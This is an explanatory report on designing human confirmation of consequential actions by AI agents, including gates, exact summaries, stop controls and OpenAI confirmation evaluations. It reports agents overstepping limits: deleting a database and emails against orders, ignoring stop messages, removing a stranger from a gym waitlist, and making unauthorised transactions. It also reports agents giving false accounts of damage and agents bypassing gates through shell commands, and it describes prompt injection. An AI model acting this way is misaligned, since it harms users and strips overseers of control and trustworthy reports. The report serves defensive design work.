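# Human confirmation of consequential actions by AI agents

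## What a confirmation is and what it must do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can use tools. It can read mail, fill in web forms, run commands or move money, and it works out the steps itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, notes that agents are meant to operate without continuous human intervention. This makes them useful but also makes their errors more harmful. An agent with access to a tenant's bank account can send money to the wrong person if it gets the landlord's account number wrong, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake would only produce a wrong sentence.

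Many agents therefore stop before certain actions and ask a person whether to proceed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. A *pending action* is one that the agent has proposed and the system has not yet carried out. The *approval prompt* is the screen or spoken question used to ask for a decision on it. The *confirmation* is the whole exchange, in which a person sees or hears what is pending and then approves, corrects or cancels it.

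### Which actions are consequential

People who are asked to confirm every action begin to approve without reading (approval fatigue), so a designer has to decide which actions need confirmation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they do if they are wrong. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* use much the same idea to set levels of control. Reading files or logs and editing a local copy need no approval. A draft that colleagues can see calls for a notice. Sending an email, publishing a grade or deploying software needs a person's approval of that exact action, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure with stricter logging. The level should depend on the action's effect rather than how hard it is to program, since an email to every customer may take one line of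 code.

Harm to someone outside the conversation is easy to overlook. In August 2026 an Australian named Andrew, who was testing the popular agent program OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude as its model, told it to book a gym class. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved a place months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It removed another customer from the list. When he told it to reverse this, it replied that it could not add the person back. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explained that the booking system had no check to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. Hardly any money was at stake, so a rule requiring confirmation only for large purchases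 would have allowed all of these actions without it. In a notice about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to have a human review what agents do, particularly where other users or outside services are involved.

The six agencies make the system's designers or operators, not the agent, responsible for writing the rules that trigger a prompt. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a reason: hostile text that steers the agent can also steer a second model that rates the risk, so fixed rules should determine the final decision. But fixed rules are crude. Wang and colleagues point out that whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a project folder depends on the project, and no list of forbidden commands can account for that. A fixed rule is probably good enough for money leaving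 a bank account.

### What a confirmation guards against

Agents make simple mistakes, such as misreading a request, choosing the wrong one of two similar names, or filling a gap in what they know with a plausible guess.

Agents are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, which is text planted in a page, file or message that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. The joint guidance gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-reading agent to download malware. A tenant might receive an email that appears to be from the landlord, with "new bank details" and a line addressed to the tenant's agent.

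Even an agent that understands the goal can go beyond what the user asked in order to reach it. The agencies describe an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. Vivek Vuppala, a product leader, describes a smaller case from his own testing in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team had built an assistant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was tomorrow. Although nobody had attacked the agent, within seconds it skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly.

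Wang and colleagues give several reasons for asking a person to confirm an action instead of having a second model check it. The strongest is that the user may have information the models lack. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves most of the decisions open, and no model, however capable, can supply a fact that the user never mentioned. For example, only the tenant knows that a flatmate paid the rent yesterday. Wang and colleagues also argue that a judging model is open to the same planted text as the agent, which is true, though better judges might resist it. They add that all 21 systems in their survey keep people involved in some way, but adoption is weak evidence that a safeguard works, and the same paper calls human participation in its current form broken.

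### One rent payment, from proposal to receipt

Suppose that in October 2026 a tenant writes to her bank's chat assistant: pay my landlord the rent, 2,400 dollars, on the first.

The agent should only propose an action. It turns her sentence into a structured request (a transfer, 2,400 dollars, "landlord", 1 November) and passes that to other software. An *enforced gate* sits between the request and the payment system. It is program code outside the model that will not run an action until the system has recorded an approval. Without the gate, the only protection is an instruction such as "always ask before paying", which the model might not follow. UT Austin's slides give the example of an agent on the coding service Replit, which erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives in July 2025 although its user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes. The agent had working credentials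 for the database, and only the user's instructions protected it.

Next, software has to find out which account "landlord" refers to. It searches the tenant's saved payees, and if two match, such as her current and previous landlords, the assistant should ask which she means. Software also checks that she may pay from this account, that the balance covers the sum, and that the bank can send the payment on the requested date. If the bank sends transfers only on working days, the money would leave on Monday, 2 November 2026, because the 1st is a Sunday. The *validated parameters* are the details that software has checked and resolved to real accounts or objects. Without this step, the tenant would approve a payment to "landlord" and the money would go to whatever account the agent took that to mean. The lookup will still return a fraudster's account if one is already saved under the landlord's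 name.

From those values the software builds an *exact summary*, a statement of the pending action that owes nothing to the agent's own description. Many prompts offer the tenant something closer to this:

> Allow this action? Yes / No

An exact summary of the same transfer would look more like this:

> Send $2,400.00 from Checking (ending 0318) to Hartwell Property Management (ending 4471). The money leaves on Monday, November 2, because November 1 is a Sunday. Your request: "Pay my landlord the rent, 2,400 dollars, on the first." Approve / Change / Cancel

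The vague prompt would fit any action, so a user who says yes to it approves whatever the agent is about to do. A longer prompt would not help if the agent wrote it, because an agent that a planted email has steered to a new account may well describe the payment as "the usual rent". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the actual tool and recipient as monitoring software recorded them, and repeating the user's original restriction word for word so that she need not rely on memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a colour that shows how easily the action can be undone and a panel that opens to show the agent's reasons for it. Those reasons call for some caution because they come from the model, and a misled model can give persuasive reasons for the wrong payment.

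The tenant now sees that Monday is a day late. She chooses "Change" and moves the date to Friday, October 30. Her correction creates a new pending action, which goes through the same checks and produces a new summary. If the prompt had offered only yes and no, she would have had to cancel and start over or, to save effort, let the rent go out late. If she doesn't answer, the agent should never treat her silence as permission. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* has the agent pause, and AWS recommends a time limit after which the system normally blocks the action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can work on other tasks until the answer arrives.

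A confirmation is of little use unless the bank knows who gave it. The tenant's signed-in session may be enough for a 2,400-dollar payment to a long-standing payee. If the same sum is going to an account that someone added this morning, the bank has reason to use *step-up authentication*, which means asking for stronger proof of identity when an action carries more risk than the login covered. Biometric Update's article suggests requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a biometric check or a tap that releases a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces a password. Without this step, the transfer can be approved by anyone holding her unlocked phone, or by an agent that can click the confirmation button itself.

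Before the money moves, the system compares what is about to run with what the tenant approved. Without this check, the agent could send the payment to a different account from the one she approved. *Binding* ties an approval to one set of parameters, so any change voids it. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the system saves the complete call when it asks for approval and later runs that saved copy. This keeps the parameters fixed, but the balance may fall or the landlord may close the account before the call runs. The Texas slides therefore have the system recheck these conditions at the last moment and let an unused approval expire after 15 minutes. If something has changed, the system stops and prepares a new request.

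The final step is a receipt that shows the transaction number, the amount, the account that received it, and who approved it and when. The receipt has to come from the bank's records because the agent's own report may be wrong. After the Replit deletion, the agent falsely told its user that recovery was impossible, and until someone checked, the user had only the agent's word for what had happened. A receipt also prevents double payment. If the connection fails after the bank accepts the transfer but before the agent gets the result, an agent that can't look up the transfer may try again and pay the landlord twice, for a total of 4,800 dollars. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number and doesn't create a second request.

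### Four questions for any confirmation

Paying rent is an easy case because it has one payee and one amount. Deleting mail or running code is messier, and some confirmations take place by voice, but the same four questions apply.

1. Does the prompt appear when it should? A perfect summary protects nobody if the agent acts without showing it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked the user by default, yet both also appeared to let an AI check approve some actions automatically. When the researchers asked Claude for its reason, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. That answer is a model's account of itself and may not describe the real mechanism. Either way, the users had less control than the default setting suggested.

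2. Does it show what will run? The recipient, the amount and anything else that could be wrong should come from validated parameters. Sometimes one action is too little to show. A user may have forbidden an outcome that several permitted steps produce together, and for that reason *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* wants the prompt to state the combined effect of the pending action and the relevant steps before it.

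3. Does the person examine it? The approval log cannot settle this, because a yes after careful reading and a yes by reflex leave the same entry. The direct way to find out is to put bad actions in front of people and count how many they stop.

4. Does the "yes" come from the right person and cover only that action? The tenant's approval of one transfer gives the agent no general authority over her account. She may still want a *standing rule*, a decision made in advance for a whole class of actions, so that the same rent can go to the same account every month without a prompt. AWS accepts such grants for routine operations if they cover a specific command or set of parameters and the user can revoke them. It advises against any grant that approves all future operations of a type without such limits. For the tenant, that would be a button marked "always allow payments".

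## An inbox deleted after the user said to ask first

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 messages without asking and kept going while she told it to stop from her phone.

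### What the screenshots show, and what may explain them

Yue posted her account on X on 23 February. She had told the agent "don't action until I tell you to", according to Willison (2026), a programmer who copied the account to his weblog that day. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her screenshots show the agent running commands on her real inbox. One command carries the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. Another comment reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

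Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered her order. The agent replied that it did and that it had violated the order, according to a later screenshot reported in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. It also wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". If so, many of the messages were probably recoverable.

Yue attributes the deletion to *context compaction*. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that this text includes every email the agent reads as well as the conversation. When the text reaches the limit, software replaces older parts with a summary. Yue believes that her large inbox triggered this and that the summary left out her instruction to ask first.

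Nobody has independently confirmed that. Yue herself had doubts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and that maybe she had missed something. PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that the whole story was invented. The OECD's incident database has an entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, but an AI system generated its summary, so it isn't independent confirmation.

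Compaction is at least a plausible cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 28, compaction removed an instruction, and in 38 the model ignored one. The agent's "yes, I remember" fits an ignored instruction better than a lost one, but it is weak evidence because Yue's question had just restated the rule and the agent only had to agree.

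Losing an order from the start of the session to compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new ones later that evening. Those messages may have waited in a queue while it worked. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), a set of release notes from September, lists a new feature that lets users on some connections correct ongoing work before the model finishes its response, which suggests that corrections previously had to wait.

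### An order in the conversation is not a gate

Whichever explanation is right, Yue's order was the only safeguard for the inbox, just as the user's instructions had been the only safeguard for the Replit database. The order was one of thousands of pieces of text the model processed when choosing its next command.

A more capable model might ignore fewer instructions, but Zhong and colleagues note that it cannot follow one that is no longer in its context. Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file, whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. That helps with forgetting, but the rule is still only text, and an agent that disregards it can still delete the mail. Agents trained to ask of their own accord can also delete mail without asking.

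OpenClaw did have an enforced gate for commands. *Exec approvals* describes a "safety interlock" that lets a command run only if the general policy and a list of allowed programs permit it and, where the owner wants it, the user approves. The dialog shows the command with its arguments, the folder and the program that will run, and OpenClaw denies any request that nobody answers in time. But a copy of the documentation from April 2026 indicates that commands on the user's own machine ran without approval prompts by default, a setting OpenClaw labels "YOLO" ("you only live once"). If Yue's installation was set up that way in February, the gate would not have stopped commands to ask for approval.

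Switching it on might not have been enough. The dialog's "Always allow" button adds a program to the allowed list. Yue's screenshots show the agent searching her mail with a command-line tool. If that tool can also move mail to the trash, a user who clicked "Always allow" for a search may also have allowed the deletions. To prevent this, the rule would have to allow searching the inbox without allowing the agent to trash messages.

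### How a gate works, step by step

For Yue's task, a working gate would run like this:

1. The agent can read the mail but holds no permission to delete it. It submits a proposal, which is a list of specific messages and the action "move to trash".
2. Software checks the list against the mailbox and stores it as a pending action. The agent can now do something else, or crash, without affecting the proposal. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, a stored request can wait for months without keeping an agent running.
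3. Yue sees the exact summary in an application that the agent cannot operate, and she approves or rejects it there.
4. A separate process, which does have permission to delete, picks up the approved proposal. It marks the proposal as taken before it starts, so a second copy of the process finds nothing left to run.
5. If the deadline passes without an answer, the system refuses the proposal and the mail stays where it is.

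AWS describes the third step for its own workflow service. The workflow pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies this one request. An approval application receives the token, shows the decision to the reviewer and sends back the answer. Because the application holds the credentials for sending it, neither the reviewer nor the agent needs them.

Suppose the process crashes during the fourth step, after moving 90 of 200 messages to the trash. It can start again from the beginning, because moving a message to the trash twice does no harm. If the step were sending emails or paying the rent, repeating it would do harm, so the process would first have to check which actions it had already completed.

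Small coding mistakes can undo all of this. Cloudflare's guide opens with an expense workflow that waits up to seven days for approval and then processes the expense without checking that an approval arrived. A later example in the guide adds the check and raises an error if no approval arrived. If the waiting function returns an empty result at the deadline, as the later example assumes, code copied from the first example alone would process the expense even if nobody had responded.

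A confirmation gate also fails if the agent can bypass it. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the program running the agent applied its rules to built-in tools such as "read file", but the agent could reach the same files through shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. Filtering those commands doesn't solve the problem, because there are too many ways to delete a file for a filter to block them all. For email, the sound fix is to give the agent a login that cannot delete anything.

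### Correcting and cancelling

A proposal to trash 200 messages will usually be right about some and wrong about others. Yue might have wanted to keep three of them. If she could only answer yes or no, she would have to either lose those three or reject the whole list and explain what she wanted, which the agent could misread again.

AWS offers both designs in Amazon Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents. With *user confirmation*, the service pauses before a particular function and sends the function's name and parameter values to the application, which shows them to the user for a yes or no. With *return of control*, the service hands the function call to the application, which can show it to the user, run its own checks, change the parameters or reject it. An application using return of control could let Yue untick three messages and approve the other 197. The edited list would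 go back through validation, as the tenant's new payment date did.

Return of control requires more work from the developer. AWS applies it to a whole group of actions, so if searching and deleting are in the same group, every search is also sent back to the application. Putting deletion in its own group avoids that. In both designs, the application also has to supply the screen and the time limit. User confirmation is probably adequate for an action with one or two parameters, such as cancelling a single meeting, but a bulk action needs a list that the user can edit.

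Cancelling a pending action is simple because nothing has happened yet. The system marks the proposal as rejected, and the process that executes approved proposals does not run it. Cloudflare's version lets the person attach a reason, which can help the agent make a better proposal. Once execution has begun, the user needs a stop control.

### What a stop control has to do

OpenClaw also had a stop command that ordinary program code recognised. A user who replied to Yue on X pointed out that the single word "stop" aborts whatever the agent is doing. PC Gamer noticed that she had tried several variations but never that word alone. The code passed anything longer to the model as conversation.

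Version 2026.2.24-beta.1, released within days of the incident, widened the list of stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). It added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which appear in Yue's screenshots, along with stop words in other languages, and it allowed exclamation marks. The phrase must still be the entire message, so "Stop don't do anything" might well have failed again. Matching phrases is a poor design for an emergency because someone watching her mail disappear shouldn't have to guess the right wording. A stop button on the phone would remove the need to guess.

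The stop signal should bypass the model, because a model that is misinterpreting its instructions may also misinterpret an instruction to stop, and a busy model may not process it in time.

The stop also has to reach work that is already running or queued. According to the same reply on X, a user with several queued tasks had to send "stop" several times. One press should clear the queue and end the running command, because a command can contain a loop that keeps deleting without any further decision by the model. Yue did both by killing every process on the Mac mini, but she had to be in the same building to do it.

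Finally, the user needs to know which messages the agent trashed, which it archived and which it never touched before the stop took effect. That list should come from the mail service, because the agent may not report the damage accurately. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing were wrong 68 percent of the time. It apologised in 21 percent of these cases and gave a false account in the other 11 percent, for example by inventing recovery steps. "Hundreds of emails" is an honest answer by comparison, but it isn't detailed enough to restore an inbox.

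### Undo in place of asking

Many actions don't need a confirmation prompt if the user can easily reverse them. An agent that may move mail to the trash but may not empty the trash can tidy an inbox without interrupting the user, who can look through the folder later. With delayed sending, the program holds each outgoing message for a few minutes so the user can pull it back. A longer delay gives more protection but makes urgent messages late.

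Undoing a harmful action depends on somebody noticing it in time. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish when users became aware of the harm, users noticed at once in 83 percent, later in 10 percent, and never in 8 percent (figures are rounded). When users never noticed, it was typically because the agent had silently leaked a password or key.

The saved copy must also be out of the agent's reach. Programmers often rely on Git, a system that records earlier versions of a project, but Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete along with the project. Among the reports where the outcome was clear, users permanently lost at least some data in 40 percent and needed considerable effort to repair the damage in another 29 percent.

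### Evidence from damaged files

The same study is the best available evidence on how approvals figure in real accidents with files. It covers 290 reports about 13 agent programs, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 identify a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The user's review of the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session (approval fatigue). In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative.

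A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" is uninformative because it looks routine, yet approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Long commands are no more informative. When asked to replace one word in a file, Codex produced a multi-part script with error handling and offered the user a button to stop asking about that editing command.

These counts don't measure how often approvals fail, because people post about disasters and seldom about the times an approval prompt prevented one. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, which the researchers checked by hand. Still, the 80 cases suggest that adding more prompts may not fix an unsafe agent.

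Zhong and colleagues propose moving the user's decision to the end of the agent's work. Their filesystem, YoloFS, lets the agent change files freely but keeps the changes in a separate store, so they look real to the agent while the originals stay untouched. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and either commits the changes or discards them. The agent cannot commit them itself. After each command, it receives a list of the files that command affected, and it can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS still prompts the user about sensitive access, such as reading a private key. Each prompt includes the file's name, and YoloFS treats an unanswered prompt as a refusal.

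The researchers first tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent regarded as part of deployment. The changes were still waiting for the user's review, so the user could have rejected them.

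The words "could have" are needed because no users took part. A program answered the prompts by a fixed rule, and nobody measured whether a person reading the final list would have caught those three. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test, the researchers committed more than 100,000 files at once, and no one is going to read a list that long.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 interventions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often (99 and 98 percent). Codex also needed 0.4. The study counted an intervention only when the agent could not proceed without the user, so it left out the user's review at the end. YoloFS therefore moves some of the user's work to that review. This may still be an improvement, because a list of changed files is easier to judge than a command that has not yet run.

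### What nobody can undo

Staging works for files on the user's machine because the filesystem controls them, but it cannot take back a leaked secret. YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent reads a private key because reading changes no file and so leaves nothing to restore. An email cannot be recalled once the recipient has read it, nor can a published document once others have copied it. Emptying the trash removes the ability to restore deleted files, which is what made deleting them safe.

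Other actions can be reversed only by someone else. When the OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from a gym waiting list, it could not put that person back, even if its user wanted it to. A single request can also combine actions the user can undo with actions the user can't. If an agent forwards a confidential message to the wrong person and then deletes the original, the user can restore the original from the trash, but the recipient still has the copy. The forwarding therefore needs approval beforehand, even if the deletion doesn't.

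## Browser agents that decide when to ask

An enforced gate works for email because a mail service has a specific command for moving a message to the trash. Many websites offer no such commands, so an agent has to use the buttons and text boxes made for people, and monitoring software cannot easily detect which click spends money. Since its first browser agent in January 2025, OpenAI has dealt with this mainly by training the model itself to recognise when to ask.

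### Why a click is hard to classify

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes how such an agent works. The developer's program sends the model a task, and the model replies with a list of actions, such as clicks and keystrokes. The program runs them in order, then sends back a new screenshot so the model can plan its next step. This repeats until the model requests no further actions.

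Suppose the tenant from the rent example asks a browser agent to buy a desk lamp. One of its actions might be "click at 640 across, 410 down". That instruction looks the same whether the button at that spot reads "Next page" or "Place order". The button's wording may not show what the click will do either, since "Continue" can lead to a summary page in one shop and charge the card in another. Some pages have no final button. Moving a switch in a document's sharing settings, for example, can make the document public immediately.

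A confirmation check that receives only a click's coordinates can either stop every click, which would make the agent useless, or let every click through. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the model named browser operations instead of raw clicks. OpenAI supports this with a separate set of tools. The program may then receive a button's label, such as "Continue", before the agent presses it. But the website controls both the label and what the button does, so the label may not show what the click will do.

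The agent can also choose the right button but miss it. If "Archive" and "Delete" are next to each other, an agent trying to archive may click "Delete" instead, and it won't have asked for the approval that deleting needs because archiving is harmless. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats click accuracy as the foundation of this kind of system and advises developers to shrink screenshots before sending them to the model.

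### What OpenAI wants its agents to ask about

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested the model behind Operator, its first browser agent, on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). A user could have reversed eight of the errors within a few minutes. In the other five, the agent sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and twice removed labels from emails in bulk.

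OpenAI ranked actions by how much harm they could do and how easy that harm would be to reverse. Its browser agent, Operator, had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It had to refuse some tasks, including stock trades and banking transactions. ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025 and later absorbed Operator. It also had to ask before changing who could open a document in cloud storage, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Under these rules, the agent could buy a tenant a lamp once she agreed, but it should have refused to pay her rent by bank transfer.

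For the second version of Operator, in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) added training examples to teach the model when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Refusing takes the same kind of judgement as asking, and the model can get it wrong. ChatGPT agent refused 89 percent of test tasks involving high-stakes financial activities such as account transfers, whereas the second Operator had refused 98 percent.

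Operator asked short questions. When a user told it to delete all emails under one Gmail label, it said it had selected them and was about to delete them, and asked whether to proceed. It didn't say how many emails it had selected or whether the user could recover them. The user could look at the page in the agent's browser, but the question contained the agent's own description of the action rather than an exact summary.

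OpenAI claims that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. The card gives no calculation, but the number is close to the share of risky actions that Operator asked about, so OpenAI appears to assume that users always catch the mistake when asked to confirm. If users caught half of the mistakes, the reduction would be closer to 46 percent. They might miss some in cases like the medication reminder, where the user has to remember the correct date and notice that the agent chose a different one.

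### Confirmation recall

*Confirmation recall* is the share of cases needing confirmation in which the agent asked for it. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and found an average recall of 92 percent. In the later card, OpenAI reported similar recall for three models: 90.8 percent for the original Operator, 92.1 percent for the second Operator and 91.0 percent for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says the 91.0 percent is an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were false negatives, which presumably means that the agent had asked properly and the test marked it wrong.

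Recall of 91 percent sounds high, but misses add up over a long task. Suppose a task contains 20 actions that need confirmation, and the agent's misses are independent of each other. The chance that it asks all 20 times is 0.91 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 15 percent. The chance of at least one unasked action is therefore

1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.85

If half of the recorded failures were errors in the test, the true recall is 95.5 percent and the chance falls to about 60 percent. A simple purchase may contain only two such actions, in which case the chance is 17 percent even at 91 percent recall.

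An agent's failures to ask are unlikely to be independent. If it doesn't recognise the bulk removal of labels as risky, it will probably fail to ask about it every time. The failures would then cluster in fewer tasks, so any given task would be less likely to contain one, but the affected tasks would contain more of them. The agent would still take an average of 1.8 in every 20 actions without asking.

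How much this matters depends on which actions the agent takes without asking. ChatGPT agent's recall was 100.0 percent for financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9 percent for high-stakes messages. At that rate, in a task with 20 such messages, there is only a 2 percent chance that the agent sends one without asking. Most misses therefore probably involved less serious actions, though restoring deleted email labels, for example, may still take an afternoon.

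Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent but cause approval fatigue. The Operator card doesn't report how many confirmation requests were unnecessary, so readers cannot tell how often the agent asked needlessly while reaching 92 percent recall. OpenAI did count false alarms for a different safeguard in Operator, a monitor that pauses the agent when a page seems to contain a prompt injection. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

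### From a trained habit to a written policy

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained a single set of rules about when to ask the user into each model. With GPT-5.4 in March, it began training the model to follow a *confirmation policy*, a set of written instructions for when it must get the user's approval. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI sets a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions, and developers who build on the model can add their own. For example, a travel company might want its agent to ask before any non-refundable booking but not before a free 24-hour hold.

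The main advantage is speed, because OpenAI can rewrite a policy as soon as someone finds a gap, without retraining the model. It did so for dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September 2026. Testers acting as attackers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the policy and retested some of the scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the changes mitigated the problems, even where the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

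Users had less say than developers. In March 2026, OpenAI had the technical means to let users write their own policies, such as stricter rules for some actions, but did not offer this option. Users may have more room to loosen the rules. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour now class the control of side effects as a principle that users can explicitly override. This may suit users who want fewer interruptions, but it makes the platform-wide policy more important for payments.

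Like Yue's order to her OpenClaw agent, a policy is still text that the model reads. OpenAI has trained its models to give the policy priority, but other instructions can weaken its effect. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files while working as a coding agent with full access to their computers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model can take destructive actions instead of asking, and that developers' instructions to be especially persistent make this worse.

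The model asks its question in text, which the surrounding program may not be able to handle. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, describes an early preview model that reported "Confirming action X with user" in its reasoning summary. The field that should have listed checks for the user to approve was empty, so the program had nothing to acknowledge and got stuck. The pending action was only a screenshot, and stalling over something so harmless gives a developer a reason to turn confirmations off.

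### What the confirmation scores measure

OpenAI introduced a new version of its confirmation test with GPT-5.4, so the 2026 scores cannot be compared with the 91 percent from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) continue the series of scores. A perfect score is 1.00.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
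| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Written policies don't seem to have changed the scores much, since GPT-5.2 Thinking, which predates the change in training, did as well as GPT-5.4. The small drops since then are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report the number of tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, accepts that the model marks the actions people care most about, but worries that this may not carry over to dangers nobody thought to test, or to a model that has turned against its user.

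OpenAI also doesn't explain whether these scores penalise unnecessary questions. It measures such questions separately, in ordinary use of ChatGPT. For GPT-5.4, it took a sample of past conversations, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply and used software to label the results. One label was "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which OpenAI groups with deceptive behaviours because its earlier research had reported it as a deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The sample represents ChatGPT conversations in general, so it gives little idea of how often a browser agent interrupts a purchase unnecessarily.

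GPT-5.6 Sol's results give reason to doubt how much the confirmation scores capture. In tests of agentic coding, OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though they still did so rarely. Yet the general confirmation score fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. A harder test two months later revealed a much larger weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without the policy

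For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI tested what the agent did as well as how it followed instructions. It placed the models in realistic workplace applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. It deliberately gave them tasks with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and easily confused items, but each task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted how often a run ended in a harmful outcome that the user had not wanted, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak. It ran the test once without a confirmation policy and once with the default policy. The rates for unauthorised transactions probably cover only tasks that could lead to one, because Sol's rate without the policy is higher than its rate for misaligned outcomes of any kind.

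| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, describes Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised transactions. Without the policy, Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's. Under the default settings, the comparison relevant to most users, it was less than twice as high. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, reached 4.6 percent with the policy, almost the same as Astra.

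The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions and more than a third of Astra's. The smaller effect on Astra suggests that training had already taught it much of what the policy requires. The policy did not lower Astra's leak rate, which was 4.3 percent without it and 4.5 percent with it. The difference may be noise, but a leak may also be harder to recognise in time, because an agent can disclose private information through any text box, while a purchase usually has a final step.

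Sol's confirmation score for financial transactions was 0.98 in July, yet in this test its rate of unauthorised transactions was 7.4 percent even with the policy. The two tests measure different things, so the results don't conflict. The most likely explanation is that Sol asks reliably when a task is clear and less reliably when two items look alike or the user's wishes are uncertain, which is when a question would help most. OpenAI deliberately chose hard tasks, so none of these rates applies to everyday use.

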